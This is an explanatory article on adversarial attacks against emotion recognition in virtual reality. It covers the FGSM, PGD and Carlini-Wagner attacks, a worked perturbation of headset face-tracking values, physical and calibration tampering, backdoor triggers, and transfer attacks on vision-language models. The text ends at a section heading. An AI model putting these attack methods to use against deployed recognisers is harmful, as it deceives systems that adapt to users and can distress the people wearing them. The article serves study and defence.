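# Adversarial attacks on emotion recognition and their effects in virtual reality

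## How a virtual environment reads emotion, and what an adversarial attack is

Emotion recognition software estimates how a person feels from signals such as facial movement, voice, heart rate or brain activity. The model that makes this estimate is called an emotion recogniser. Virtual reality (VR) is a computer-generated scene that a person enters through a headset with a display in front of the eyes. Some developers combine the two so that the scene changes with the wearer's apparent mood. For example, a game might become easier when the player seems anxious. Like most machine-learning models, an emotion recogniser can give a wrong answer when someone makes a small, deliberate change to its input. Researchers call the changed input an adversarial example. In a VR scene that responds to mood, the wrong answer also changes what the person sees and hears next.

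Most of what is known about these systems comes from research prototypes. *Mapping the Landscape of Affective Extended Reality* (Lin, Jing and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 82 papers published between 2013 and 2025 on systems that sense emotion in virtual, augmented or mixed reality, 61 of them on VR. The most common signals were heart rate and electroencephalography (EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp), with 35 papers each. Only six papers used facial expression. The review excluded gesture-based systems, so it probably understates how much developers rely on movement.

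### One turn of the adaptive loop

These systems run in an adaptive loop. They sense the user, estimate the user's state, change the virtual scene and then sense the user again. *Emotion recognition in virtual reality* (Andreoletti, Leidi and colleagues, 2026) treats provoking an emotion and recognising it as two halves of one closed loop, in which the scene adapts both to the emotion the system has recognised and to the one its designers want the user to feel.

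HeartFortress, a VR game in Lin and colleagues' review, adjusts its enemies according to the player's arousal, meaning how activated or excited the player is. The game estimates arousal from sensor recordings of heart rate and electrodermal activity, which is the electrical conductance of the skin and rises with sweating. When heart rate is high, the enemies slow down by an amount that follows a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that makes the change gradual and levels it off at both ends. When skin conductance indicates falling arousal, more enemies appear, over a wider area. The sensors then record how the player's heart and sweat glands respond to the changed scene. In an evaluation, 90% of participants noticed the changes in the number of enemies and 70% noticed the changes in speed.

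The rule works like a thermostat, counteracting whatever the sensors report, which is sensible as long as the readings are right. If a reading were falsely low, the rule would send more enemies at a player who may already be tense, and nothing in the loop would correct the mistake while the reading stayed low.

Some loops contain no model trained on data. In *At the Speed of the Heart* (2025), a study of cycling in VR, the software sets a virtual character's speed according to the rider's heart-rate zone. The experimenters compared this with a character that moved at random and with no character, to separate the effect of adaptation from the effect of having company. Because this loop has no trained model to attack, someone who wanted to disturb it would have to falsify the heart-rate data.

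At the other extreme, Kulishova and Sylantiev, in *Real-time emotion recognition in virtual reality from behavioral motion*, use a learned model and no body sensors. Their software records the position and orientation of the head and hands 90 times a second on a Meta Quest 2 and divides the data into overlapping two-second windows. It smooths each window and replaces sudden spikes with the window's median. It then computes features, which are summary numbers thought to carry the emotional information. These include mean speed, jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes), the distance between hand and head, the number of gesture changes, and the dominant frequencies of movement. A statistical compression step reduces the features to 24 numbers, and a classifier assigns the window a label such as joy, focus or boredom. The designers set a limit of 30 milliseconds per window for the whole process.

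Applications use the emotion label in different ways. *Emotion Recognition in Adaptive Virtual Reality Settings* (Mousavi, Khaertdinov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone learning to operate complex equipment on a virtual copy. The software lowers the difficulty if the learner seems anxious or frustrated and raises it if the learner seems bored.

### What headsets measure and what apps receive

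Head and hand movement is the only signal that almost every headset supplies, because the headset needs it to draw the scene from the right viewpoint. But Mousavi and colleagues note that body movement alone seldom distinguishes one emotion from another, and that researchers often use it only to tell positive emotions from negative ones.

Access to the face is much more uneven. According to Meta's *Movement SDK for Unity*, a developer guide updated in April 2026, the Quest Pro is the only Quest model that tracks the eyes or uses cameras to track the face. The Quest 2, 3 and 3S estimate facial movement from the microphone. Even on the Quest Pro, the face-tracking interface gives an app only numbers, without a picture. *Unimodal and Multimodal Static Facial Expression Recognition for Virtual Reality Users* (2024) explains that five inward-facing infrared cameras feed the headset's tracking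 software, which returns 63 values between 0 and 1 at each call. Each value gives the strength of one movement, such as a dropped jaw or a raised left inner eyebrow.

Much of the research on deceiving facial recognisers alters the pixels of photographs. On a Quest Pro, an altered image would first have to pass through Meta's tracking software and still produce the 63 numbers the attacker wanted. A Quest 3 infers the "face" from microphone audio, so a sound might in principle change a facial reading.

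The other large platforms also control what sensor data an app receives. Android Developers' *Understand permissions for XR* lists eye, face and hand tracking on Google's Android XR as "dangerous" permissions, which an app must request from the user while it is running. The documentation for Unity, a widely used game engine, adds that Android XR supplies a confidence score for each region of the face and that a score of at least 0.3 indicates acceptable data. Meta's *Movement SDK OpenXR API Reference* lists separate permissions for face tracking, eye tracking and audio recording. Without the eye permission, the values for gaze direction stay empty.

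Apple is the strictest. Its *Eyes, Hands & Privacy* states that eye input on the Vision Pro "is not shared with apps, websites, or Apple". An app also needs permission to track the user's hands. When Apple presented the device to developers in 2023, apps could not access the raw camera feeds either. UploadVR's *Apple Vision Pro Apps Aren't Allowed Raw Access To The Cameras* reported that an app asking for the selfie camera would receive a video of the user's Persona, a realistic animated avatar. An outside developer could still run an emotion recogniser on that video, but it would be analysing Apple's reconstruction of the face.

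Voice is easier to obtain, since headsets have microphones and nothing covers the mouth, but many VR users do not talk. One standard set of acoustic features describes speech with 88 numbers for properties such as pitch, loudness and timing.

Measuring signals from the heart, skin, muscles and brain mostly requires extra equipment. Wristbands and rings can record pulse, skin conductance and skin temperature, though Mousavi and colleagues found that most commercial products don't provide access to the raw data. Electrodes on the chest or scalp record the heart and brain better, but they work best when the wearer sits still, which is awkward in VR. Sensors added to the headset reduce some of these problems. *PiEEG XR* (Castillo, 2026) describes a £499 face cushion for the Quest 3 with ten electrodes, offered on Kickstarter. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel HMD-Mounted Contactless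 Proxi-rPPG Sensor*, put an optical pulse sensor on the headset. Its signal was less noisy than a wrist sensor's when 20 participants moved about in VR.

### Labels for emotion, and how often recognisers get them wrong

Emotion recognisers commonly use one of two schemes to classify emotions. Paul Ekman's has six basic emotions: fear, anger, joy, sadness, disgust and surprise. James Russell's has two continuous scales, valence (from unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (from calm to excited). Designers often divide each scale in half to make four quadrants, so that anger and excitement both fall under high arousal, but anger has negative valence and excitement has positive valence.

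Skin conductance and pupil size track arousal but reveal little about valence, so neither can distinguish anger from excitement. Of the physiological signals that Mousavi and colleagues reviewed, only EEG could be used to measure both arousal and valence. They also point out that most training datasets use labels such as joy and fear, which are of little help in an application that needs to detect whether a learner is bored.

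Error rates are high even without an attacker. The most informative test on headset data is *Exploring Spontaneous Emotion Recognition from Face Tracking in Head-Mounted Displays*, presented in 2026 by Domingo-Ajenjo, Palacios-Ibañez and colleagues. They showed emotional pictures or videos to 49 people wearing a Quest Pro, recorded the facial values, and trained classifiers to sort one-second segments into eight classes: the six basic emotions, neutral, and a "non-emotional" class for things like sneezes and yawns. No participant appeared in both the training and the test data. The classifiers correctly identified 447 of 492 segments for happiness, 402 of 620 for surprise, 352 of 536 for sadness, 126 of 260 for fear and 53 of 362 for anger. Across all eight classes, they got 2,087 of 3,516 segments right, or 59%, compared with about 12% for random guessing.

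Shin and colleagues' pulse sensor reached 65% accuracy on the four quadrants, compared with 25% for guessing. An application built on either recogniser would act on a wrong estimate more than a third of the time.

Kulishova and Sylantiev report much higher figures, between 97.6% and 100%, for their motion classifiers. But their training data came from a ten-minute session in which a participant acted out movements typical of each state, such as dancing for joy and moving slowly for boredom. An algorithm grouped time windows from the session into three clusters by their movement features, and the researchers named the clusters. The classifiers then learned to predict those names from the same kind of features. These scores show that vigorous movement is easy to distinguish from standing still, but they are weak evidence about emotion.

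The labels are a problem in better studies too. *EmojiHeroVR* (Ortmann, Wang and Putzar, 2024) built its database from 37 players who reenacted emotions during a game, so a correct answer identifies the expression a player acted out. Domingo-Ajenjo and colleagues wanted spontaneous expressions. Since the headset hides much of the face, they replayed the recorded values on an avatar and had one expert label the avatar's expressions. Their 59% therefore measures agreement with that expert's labels, and the participants may have felt something else.

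Researchers have long disputed whether outward signals reveal felt emotion at all. Those who follow Ekman hold that basic emotions have characteristic facial expressions shared across cultures. Many designers of VR systems make a similar assumption about the body, and Lin and colleagues describe physiological data as an objective source that avoids the biases of asking people how they feel. The best-known challenge is a 2019 review by Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues, *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*. It found that people do scowl in anger or smile in happiness more often than chance would predict, but that expressions of the same emotion vary widely between cultures, between situations and even within one person, and that the same facial movements can go with several different emotions.

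Two details from the VR literature fit the sceptical view. Domingo-Ajenjo and colleagues gave the expert only the most distinctive 15% of their facial data. The expert still classed 3,563 of the 6,279 segments as neutral or non-emotional, although nearly all of the material was meant to provoke an emotion. Lin and colleagues themselves observe that a raised heart rate may indicate anxiety in a therapy session and excitement in a game. The interpretation of the same reading therefore depends on what the designer expects. It seems that these signals carry some information about emotion, more about arousal than about valence, and that a recogniser's output is a guess about an expression or a bodily state, which may or may not match the feeling.

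### The adversarial example, formally

The standard definition sidesteps this dispute, because it asks only whether the answer changes. Write the recogniser's input as a list of numbers x, for instance the 63 facial values, and write f(x) for the label the recogniser gives it. An adversarial example is a second input x′ that satisfies two conditions:

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε  and  f(x′) ≠ f(x)

The difference x′ − x is the perturbation, often written δ. The bars ‖ ‖ denote its size, and ε is the limit on that size. Two measures are common. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single number, so with ε = 0.02 no facial value may move by more than 0.02. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between x and x′, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If a recogniser outputs a position on the arousal scale instead of a label, the second condition requires that position to shift by at least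 a chosen amount.

In work on photographs, ε is usually small enough that a person looking at the picture sees nothing wrong. This standard does not apply neatly to a headset, where nobody inspects the stream of facial values or the raw pulse. "Close" there has to mean something like "within the normal noise of the sensor" or "too small to set off an automatic check", and an experiment on such signals is hard to interpret without knowing which definition it uses.

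The usual explanation for why tiny changes are enough, given by Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy in 2014, is that their effects add up across many inputs. Suppose a model computes a score by multiplying each input by a weight and adding up the results. An attacker who raises every input with a positive weight by ε, and lowers every input with a negative weight by ε, raises the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With 63 inputs, weights of size 1 and ε = 0.02, the score rises by 1.26. If the model took in a full second of raw facial values, at 50 readings a second, it would have 3,150 inputs and the same ε would raise the score by 63. Real networks are not linear, but they often behave as if they were when their inputs change only slightly.

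The same paper turned the idea into an attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here θ stands for the model's internal parameters and y for the correct label. L is the loss, a number that is small when the model assigns y a high probability and grows as that probability falls. The gradient ∇ₓL lists how fast the loss would rise if each number in the input increased. The sign function keeps only the direction, as +1, −1 or 0. FGSM takes a single step, moving each number in the input by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss.

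Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Aleksander Mądry and colleagues made the standard test in 2017, takes many smaller steps:

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₖ, y)) )

The subscript k counts the steps, and α is the step size, normally smaller than ε. The projection Π moves any input that leaves the permitted region back to the nearest permitted point. Under the L∞ norm, it clips each number to within ε of its original value. The attack usually starts from a random point near x. Because PGD recomputes the gradient at every step, it can follow a curved loss that FGSM's single straight step would miss, so a model that withstands FGSM may still fail against PGD.

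Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner turned the problem round. FGSM and PGD fix the size of the perturbation and look for the greatest damage. The Carlini-Wagner attack (C&W) fixes the wrong answer and looks for the smallest perturbation that produces it:

minimise  ‖δ‖₂² + c · g(x + δ),  keeping every number in x + δ within its valid range

where  g(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

The first term, ‖δ‖₂², is the squared L2 size of the perturbation. Z(x′)ᵢ is the model's raw score for label i, before the model converts it to a probability, and t is the label the attacker wants. The inner maximum is the highest score among the other labels, so g is positive whenever any of them scores higher than t. The constant κ, which is zero or more, sets the margin by which t's score should exceed the others. The constant c balances the two terms, and the attacker searches for the smallest c for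 which the attack succeeds. C&W is slower than the other two attacks and tends to find subtler perturbations.

All three methods need a gradient, but some of the recognisers above do not have a usable one. Domingo-Ajenjo and colleagues built theirs from decision trees, whose output stays constant until an input crosses a threshold and then jumps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. This makes an attack less convenient but offers little protection, because an attacker can try many inputs or work on a smoother imitation of the model.

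The data preparation may be easier to attack. The study's software keeps only the highest value that each facial movement reaches in a second, so falsifying one reading out of 50 is enough to raise a feature. It also subtracts the average recorded while each participant looked at a blank image, so tampering with that short calibration would shift every later reading for that person. Both weaknesses are inferred from the design, as the study did not include an attacker.

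### Where attackers intervene, and what they know

FGSM, PGD and C&W all change the input to a trained recogniser. Attackers can also poison the training data with false labels or doctored recordings. The most worrying result of poisoning is a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever a particular trigger is present and behave normally otherwise. The trigger for a voice recogniser might be a faint tone. Testers would probably miss the backdoor in ordinary testing because they would not know to include the tone.

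The remaining point of attack is the physical sensor. In sensor injection, sound, radio waves or other interference makes a sensor record a signal that the body never produced. Software that checks for tampering between the sensor and the model would not detect this, because the data are already false when they leave the sensor. Changing the lighting is a cruder physical influence. Mousavi and colleagues warn that lighting strongly affects pupil size, and inside a headset the light comes from the display, so whoever sets the brightness of the scene can shift an arousal estimate based on pupil size.

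An attacker's knowledge of the model matters as much as the point of entry. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's parameters and can compute gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and observe the outputs, or train a substitute model on similar data and attack that. Attacking a substitute is useful because a perturbation made for one model often works on another that does the same task, a property called transfer. A universal perturbation is one fixed change that causes errors on many different recordings. It would suit an attack on a live headset, where there is little time to compute a new perturbation for every two-second window. White-box results are best read as a worst case, but an app that includes its recogniser in the download may be fairly close to that case, since an attacker can try to extract the model from the file.

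An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce a specific answer chosen by the attacker. To make FGSM or PGD targeted, the attacker replaces y with the desired label and steps to reduce the loss instead of increasing it. The distinction matters in an adaptive loop. Under the training rule that Mousavi and colleagues describe, the software lowers the difficulty for both "anxious" and "frustrated", so an untargeted attack that turns "anxious" into "frustrated" counts as a success in the laboratory but changes nothing for the learner. Turning "anxious" into "bored" makes the exercise harder for someone who is already struggling.

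Attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs on which the attacker gets the wanted result, is hard to compare across studies because some researchers count any changed label and others count only the label the attacker chose. Some researchers leave out inputs that the model misclassified before the attack, which makes a large difference when those are 41% of the inputs.

### Attackers and operators

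Munilla Garrido, Nair and Song (2023) surveyed 74 publications on VR privacy and sorted adversaries by the part of the system they control. An adversary who controls the hardware or its firmware has access to the raw sensor data and can alter both what the app receives and what the user sees. An app's developer receives the processed data and controls the scene. The operator of a multi-user server can change data on its way to other users. Other users receive only what the server passes on, but they can talk to and interact with the target. One party may hold several of these positions, as when a developer also runs the server.

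The survey is about privacy, and most of its attackers want to learn something true about the user. An adversarial attacker wants the system to misread the user. Suppose that a recogniser correctly reports that a player is getting bored, and the company behind the game uses the report to time a sales offer. The user may be worse off even though nobody has perturbed the input and f(x) is correct. As the operator, the company would have little use for an adversarial example even if its intentions were bad, because it already controls the scene and can change it without making its own model err. Adversarial examples are mainly useful to outsiders who can reach the signal, the training data or the sensor but not the rule that determines how the system responds to a reading.

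The two problems also call for different remedies. A recogniser that resists perturbations gives an exploitative operator more reliable information about the user. Permission requests on Quest and Android headsets limit which companies receive facial data, but they do not protect an app the user has already approved from false signals.

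## Attacks on readings of the face

A headset covers the eyes, brows and forehead, so software that recognises a VR user's expression must use either images of the lower face from a camera outside the headset or the numbers produced by the headset's own face tracking. Researchers designed the published attacks on facial emotion recognisers for photographs, videos and 3D scans of uncovered faces. Whether one of these attacks would work on software for headset users depends mostly on which input the software uses.

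### What the headset leaves visible

Emotion recognisers are much less accurate when the upper face is hidden, especially if they weren't trained on covered faces. Ortmann and colleagues describe an experiment in which Georgescu and colleagues blacked out the top half of the pictures in AffectNet, a large collection of faces from the web. The accuracy of a model trained on whole faces fell from 59% to 38% on eight classes. Training on half-covered faces raised this to 49%.

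Real headsets can reduce accuracy even more. Nierula, Tomotaki-Dawoud and colleagues (2026), in *Occlusion-Robust Multimodal Emotion Recognition in VR*, ran OpenFace 3.0, an established face-analysis program, on lower-face video of people wearing a headset. Its accuracy across seven classes was about 16%, barely above the 14% expected from guessing. Their own image model, trained on such video, scored 41% on macro-F1, a measure that gives every emotion equal weight. Using signals from electrodes over the facial muscles gave 43%, and combining them with the video gave 51%. These figures are rough because the test set contained only two people.

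The EmojiHeroVR database allows a direct comparison between pictures and face-tracking values because Ortmann and colleagues recorded both at once. Two webcams filmed the players while a Quest Pro logged its 63 values. Three students then labelled one frame for each acted emotion. They recognised the intended emotion 72% of the time on average, and the researchers kept only frames that at least two of them had labelled correctly. On these frames, an image network reached 69.84% accuracy across seven classes for players who were not in its training data. *Unimodal and Multimodal Static Facial Expression Recognition for Virtual Reality Users* reports 73.02% from the face-tracking values alone and 80.42% from values and pictures combined. The best model for the values alone was logistic regression, which multiplies each value by a weight and adds up the results. More elaborate models did slightly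 worse. All of them confused anger with disgust more than any other pair, for at least 22 of the 54 anger samples.

In *FRAME VR*, Sribabu, Rai and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on 5,602 facial movements from 45 Quest Pro wearers who watched film clips while trying to hide what they felt. The network identified the correct emotion out of six only 32.2% of the time when tested on new wearers. A model given only the schedule of the clips, with no facial data, was correct 70.3% of the time. An attacker has little room to reduce the facial network's accuracy further, though a targeted attack might still make its errors consistent.

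### A worked attack on face-tracking values

Logistic regression is linear, so simple arithmetic can show how an attack on it would work. In the example below, a model uses five face-tracking values to decide between anger and disgust. The readings and weights are invented.

| Face-tracking value | Original reading | Weight | Reading after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brow lowerer | 0.60 | +3.0 | 0.58 |
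| Lid tightener | 0.40 | +2.0 | 0.38 |
| Lip pressor | 0.30 | +1.5 | 0.28 |
| Nose wrinkler | 0.35 | −4.0 | 0.37 |
| Upper lip raiser | 0.25 | −2.5 | 0.27 |

The recogniser multiplies each reading by its weight, adds the results and subtracts a constant, 0.8 here. A positive score s means anger and a negative one means disgust:

s = (3.0 × 0.60) + (2.0 × 0.40) + (1.5 × 0.30) − (4.0 × 0.35) − (2.5 × 0.25) − 0.8 = 0.225

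Logistic regression converts the score into a probability of anger, p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), which gives 56%. If anger is the correct label, the loss is L = −ln p, and its gradient for reading i is

∂L/∂xᵢ = −(1 − p) wᵢ

Since 1 − p is always positive, each gradient component has the opposite sign to its weight. The FGSM step therefore lowers the three readings with positive weights by ε and raises the other two by ε. The absolute values of the weights add up to 13, so with ε = 0.02 the score falls by 0.02 × 13 = 0.26, to −0.035, and the recogniser outputs disgust.

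Changing any single reading by 0.02 would not have flipped the answer. The nose wrinkler has the largest weight, and changing it by 0.02 would have moved the score by only 0.08. The attacker would have to raise that reading by about 0.056, nearly three times as much, to flip the answer without changing the others.

The original reading was close to the boundary. Changing a more confident reading, with a score of 2 and a probability of 88%, would need an ε of about 0.15 in this five-value model, which is a large jump. If the recogniser used all 63 values with the same average absolute weight of 2.6, the absolute weights would add up to about 164 and an ε of 0.012 would be enough.

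That last figure somewhat overstates the attacker's power. A model with more inputs usually gives each one a smaller weight, so the sum grows more slowly than the number of inputs. Face-tracking values also cannot go below 0, the value for an inactive movement, so some of the downward steps are unavailable. However, the attacker does not need PGD, because the gradient of a linear two-class model keeps the same signs everywhere and a single FGSM step already does the most damage possible within ε.

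A search of recent preprints found no published attack on headset face-tracking values. Such an attack would be simple to compute, so the gap probably reflects a lack of interest so far. An attacker would have to intercept the readings between the tracking software and the recogniser, for instance through a compromised plug-in. They could then replace the readings outright, and would need to keep the changes small only to avoid detection.

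### Published attacks on pictures and scans

Baia, Biondi and colleagues (2022), in *Lie to Me*, fooled a recogniser with ordinary photo filters. They took ten Instagram-style filters, such as Clarendon and Gingham, and searched for a sequence of three, four or five that would change the label the model gave a photograph. One algorithm generated new sequences by recombining the better ones and occasionally swapping a filter at random. A second algorithm, running inside the first, tuned the intensity and strength of each filter. The search favoured candidates that changed the label and kept the picture structurally similar to the original. This is a black-box attack, and the settings imply about 1,500 trial versions of every photograph.

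The researchers attacked MobileNetV2, a small image network that they had retrained on AffectNet faces in eight classes. They tested the attack on 80 photographs that the network had classified correctly and counted any wrong label as a success. The attack succeeded on 73 photographs (91.25%) with three filters, 75 (93.75%) with four and 77 (96.25%) with five.

The count is fair because it excludes photographs the model had already misread, but there were only ten per emotion. The recogniser may also have been an easy target. Its training pictures were randomly flipped and shifted by a few pixels, but not varied in brightness or contrast, two of the things the filters change. It is also unclear how natural the results look. The paper calls them natural-looking, but reports that most similarity scores were very low, on a scale where 1 means identical. The plotted quantity may be 1 minus the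 score, which the search minimised. The study had no human raters, who could have settled the question.

A search that needs hundreds of tries per picture is too slow for live video. Low, Tanvy and colleagues (2022), in *AdverFacial*, computed a universal perturbation in advance. The perturbation targets models that recognise micro-expressions, which are involuntary facial movements lasting between a twenty-fifth and a fifth of a second that may reveal a feeling someone is trying to hide. Starting from no perturbation, the algorithm works through a set of videos. If the model still gives a video its original label, the algorithm finds the smallest extra change that would alter the label, adds it to the total, and trims the total to the permitted size. It stops once the model misreads enough of the videos.

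In the paper's main formula, the perturbation has three numbers per frame, one for each colour channel, or 288 for a 96-frame clip. Every pixel in a frame shifts by the same amount, so the result would look like a faint flicker in the colour of the whole picture.

In white-box tests, the attack had a fooling rate of 62% to 68% on three micro-expression datasets. An earlier method that adds a pattern around the picture's border had a rate of 19% to 32%. Low and colleagues also tested transfer between two networks on one dataset. A perturbation made for the first network fooled the second 55% of the time, and one made for the second fooled the first 62% of the time.

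These rates come from very little data. The dataset in the transfer test has 206 videos, and the researchers set aside a fifth, about 41, for testing. The paper gives no accuracy for unaltered videos, so some of the "fooled" ones may have been misclassified even without the attack. It defines a measure of how visible the perturbation is but reports no values for it.

Three-dimensional scans raise a different problem. An expression is a shape, so an attack that moves the points of a scan may simply give the face another expression, and then the recogniser has not made a mistake. Cengiz, Gülşen and colleagues (2024), in *ε-Mesh Attack*, avoid this by keeping every point on the original surface. They start from a mesh, a surface made of small triangles, with one point at the centre of each triangle. At each step the attack computes the gradient g for a point and removes the part that would lift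 the point off its triangle:

p̂ = p + α ( g − ((g · n) / (n · n)) n )

Here p is the point's current position, p̂ its new one, α the step size and n a vector perpendicular to the triangle. If the new position falls outside the triangle, the attack moves the point back, either to the nearest point of the triangle or along a line towards the centre. The ε in the name is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks the permitted area within each triangle.

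The abstract gives success rates of 99.72% and 97.06% for the two networks. Those figures are 100% minus the accuracy after the attack, averaged over three datasets, so they count faces that the networks already misread as successes. Only the Bosphorus dataset consists entirely of emotion labels. The others include facial movements such as an open mouth. The Bosphorus percentages fit a test set of 84 faces, which would mean that one network went from 58 correct answers to none and the other from 51 to 6, a success rate of about 88% on the faces it had read correctly. The attack is strong even on this stricter count. Standard PGD reduced both networks to zero accuracy, but it moved the points almost twice as far on average and pushed many of them off the face.

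*SRED*, a thesis on software that monitors drivers' emotions, reports the sharpest drop in accuracy from a transfer attack. MobileNetV2's accuracy on KDEF, a set of posed portraits, fell from 74.11% to 7.77% when the adversarial examples came from a similarly trained model. Both models were trained to focus on the eyes, nose and mouth, but a headset would hide the eyes from an outside camera.

### Models that read emotion on request

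Developers no longer have to train an emotion recogniser, because general vision-language models, which take in pictures and answer in words, can name an emotion when prompted. *Emotion Across Speech and Faces* (2026) tested three open models of this kind on AffectNet by having them choose among five emotions. Several searches found no attacks on how such models read emotion. The closest work attacks the same type of model in other tasks, and it gives little reason to expect emotion recognition to be safer.

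Many of these models share a vision encoder, which turns the picture into numbers for the language part to process. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) describes how an attacker can develop a perturbation on a freely available encoder and use it against any system that contains that encoder. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) presents a universal perturbation for CLIP, a widely used family of encoders, that transfers across models, kinds of data and tasks. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues made models give confident answers about the wrong picture. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that attacks reduced models to near-zero performance, but that randomly transforming the picture before the model received it restored much of the lost performance.

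An attacker may not need a gradient if the model relies on a crude cue. *Reading Smiles* (2025) found that vision-language models perform differently on faces with and without visible teeth, and that GPT-4o, the best model tested, bases much of its judgement of emotion on the position of the eyebrows. A headset hides the eyebrows but not the teeth. Nobody seems to have measured how the models behave on faces covered this way, but a change to the mouth might well affect their judgement more than it does when the whole face is visible.

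In VR, such a model would need an input image, which could come from an outside camera, the Persona video on a Vision Pro, or a recording of someone's avatar in a shared space. Attacks on identity recognition from still images are moving in a similar direction. *Diffusion-Driven Deceptive Patches* (2026) uses an image generator to make small patches that defeat identity checks, and notes that hardly anyone has tried the technique on expression recognition.

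### Perturbations as protection

*Lie to Me* and *AdverFacial* both aim to protect the person in the picture. Baia and colleagues worry about shops, advertisers and political parties that read people's reactions to influence them. Low and colleagues, who wrote during the Covid pandemic, when video calls had multiplied, argue that people should be able to choose which emotions they reveal. From this point of view, the recogniser is a threat to privacy and a high attack success rate is desirable.

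A perturbation is fixed once the picture is published, so improved software may later overcome it. Neither study tested its perturbations on a model retrained to resist them. The nearest evidence comes from identity recognition. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021) examined LowKey and Fawkes, which had half a million downloads by April 2021. Both tools alter people's photographs before they post them. An updated version of *Ulixes* (2020), which describes a rival tool, summarises the 2021 paper's finding that both tools fail if the people running the recognition software wait for better models or train one to withstand the alterations. *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible* (2025) likewise argues that perturbations cannot reliably protect faces in photographs.

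The comparison with Fawkes and LowKey is imperfect, because they try to corrupt the data from which a model learns a particular person's face, and an emotion recogniser does not need any pictures of that person. If anything, this makes it harder for people to protect themselves from emotion recognition. A company could apply random Instagram-style filters to any set of labelled faces and retrain its recogniser on the result, since the filters are public and do not change the correct labels. Such training would probably remove much of the protection that *Lie to Me* offers to photographs already online.

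The AdverFacial perturbation looks even weaker. Because it is universal, anyone with one protected clip and its original could recover it by subtracting one from the other. If it amounts to three numbers per frame, a recogniser could cancel most of it without retraining by subtracting each frame's average colour. Both predictions follow from the published designs, and a simple experiment could test them.

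Protection is more likely to work on a live call, where the user can replace a perturbation that has stopped working. But the user has to know that it has stopped, and a company that reads emotions covertly will not announce that it has changed models. The 2026 survey *Adversarial Attacks for Good* compares protective filters partly by whether they work on models their designers could not access and whether they survive the processing that platforms apply to uploads. The filters in *Lie to Me* have not been shown to do either.

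Even when the protection works, it has a drawback, because the recogniser still returns a label and that label is wrong. In *Lie to Me*, the recogniser labelled more than half of the neutral faces as sad and more than half of the surprised ones as afraid. Someone who wanted to keep a neutral mood private might end up in a database as unhappy. *Machine Pareidolia* (2026) deliberately causes a similar error by editing the expression in a photograph so that face recognition mistakes the person for somebody else. In VR, refusing the face-tracking permission is simpler and more dependable than any of these methods, although an app that uses the same tracking values to animate an avatar would lose them too.

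### Which attacks could reach a camera inside a headset

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *REFA*, describe a face tracker developed at Meta. Five infrared cameras inside the headset take pictures of 400 by 400 pixels, 30 times a second. Two cameras film the eyes and brows, two the mouth, and one the area between the eyebrows. A neural network turns the five pictures into 53 values for facial movements, and an emotion recogniser would work from those values.

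In theory, an attacker who knew both models could chain their gradients and treat them as one, so the extra stage is not a real barrier. Access is the larger obstacle, since apps never receive the pictures, and an attacker who controlled the headset's own software could write false values directly instead of altering the pictures.

The remaining option is physical interference. Filters that change hue or saturation are useless here because infrared pictures have no colour, though brightness and contrast still matter. An infrared lamp near the face could produce something like AdverFacial's uniform flicker, whereas a filter on a photograph has no physical counterpart inside a headset. Someone who handles a shared headset in an arcade or a clinic could also put a sticker on the face cushion. *False Reality* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that infrared patches can already mislead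 object detection by infrared cameras. It also classes expression recognition as a service that relies on a single type of sensor, so the headset has no second source to check it against. The study attacked other sensors on five VR devices but did not test the face cameras.

A sticker or lamp would have to work while the face moved and the headset slipped. Meta trained its tracker on about 18,000 people, with added synthetic pictures of glasses and facial hair, and included automatic calibration and failure detection. These measures might catch a crude obstruction, though they weren't meant to stop an attacker. The network estimates each eye's movements from that eye's camera alone, but it combines all five cameras' pictures to estimate the rest of the face, so an attacker might in principle alter the reading of the mouth with a disturbance near one eye.

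The ε-Mesh attack has no direct use in this setting, because apps get no 3D scan of the face. It is also slow. Its 250 steps took between 1.4 and 26 seconds per face, and the tracker produces a new reading every 33 milliseconds. But the idea of changing the numbers while preserving the visible face does carry over. Zhang and colleagues at Meta acknowledge that different combinations of their 53 values can produce nearly the same expression. In their system the avatar's face is a neutral shape plus a weighted sum of movement shapes:

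face = neutral + b₁B₁ + b₂B₂ + … + b₅₃B₅₃

Each b is a face-tracking value, and each B is the corresponding change in shape. An attacker could look for changes to the b values whose effects on the shape cancel out. The avatar would look the same to everyone in the room, but a recogniser that uses the b values could still output a different emotion. Nobody appears to have tried this. It would suit an attacker who can alter the values in transit to the recogniser and wants to avoid notice.

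The film system in *FRAME VR* may be the easiest target, and it uses no trained model to make its decisions. It runs on a Quest Pro and shows scenes of spoiled food and dirty kitchens. Before each film, the headset records the viewer's resting face for ten seconds. During a scene, the software takes the highest value among four readings, which measure nose wrinkling and upper-lip raising on each side of the face. If this peak is more than three standard deviations above the resting average, the software chooses the gentlest remaining scene. If it is less than one standard deviation above, the software chooses the most disgusting one. During a scene, an attacker could therefore trigger a gentler scene with a single false high reading in any of the four channels, but would have to suppress every high reading in all four to trigger a harsher one.

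An attacker could save effort by adding noise only to the ten-second recording, which would raise the standard deviation, and with it both thresholds, for the rest of the film. A viewer's real grimaces would then count as weak reactions, and the system would keep choosing the most disgusting scene available. Sribabu and colleagues did not test any attack, so this too is an inference from the design. Their viewers might not have noticed one, since only 4 of the 35 who answered thought that any of the films had responded to them.

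## Attacks on readings of the voice

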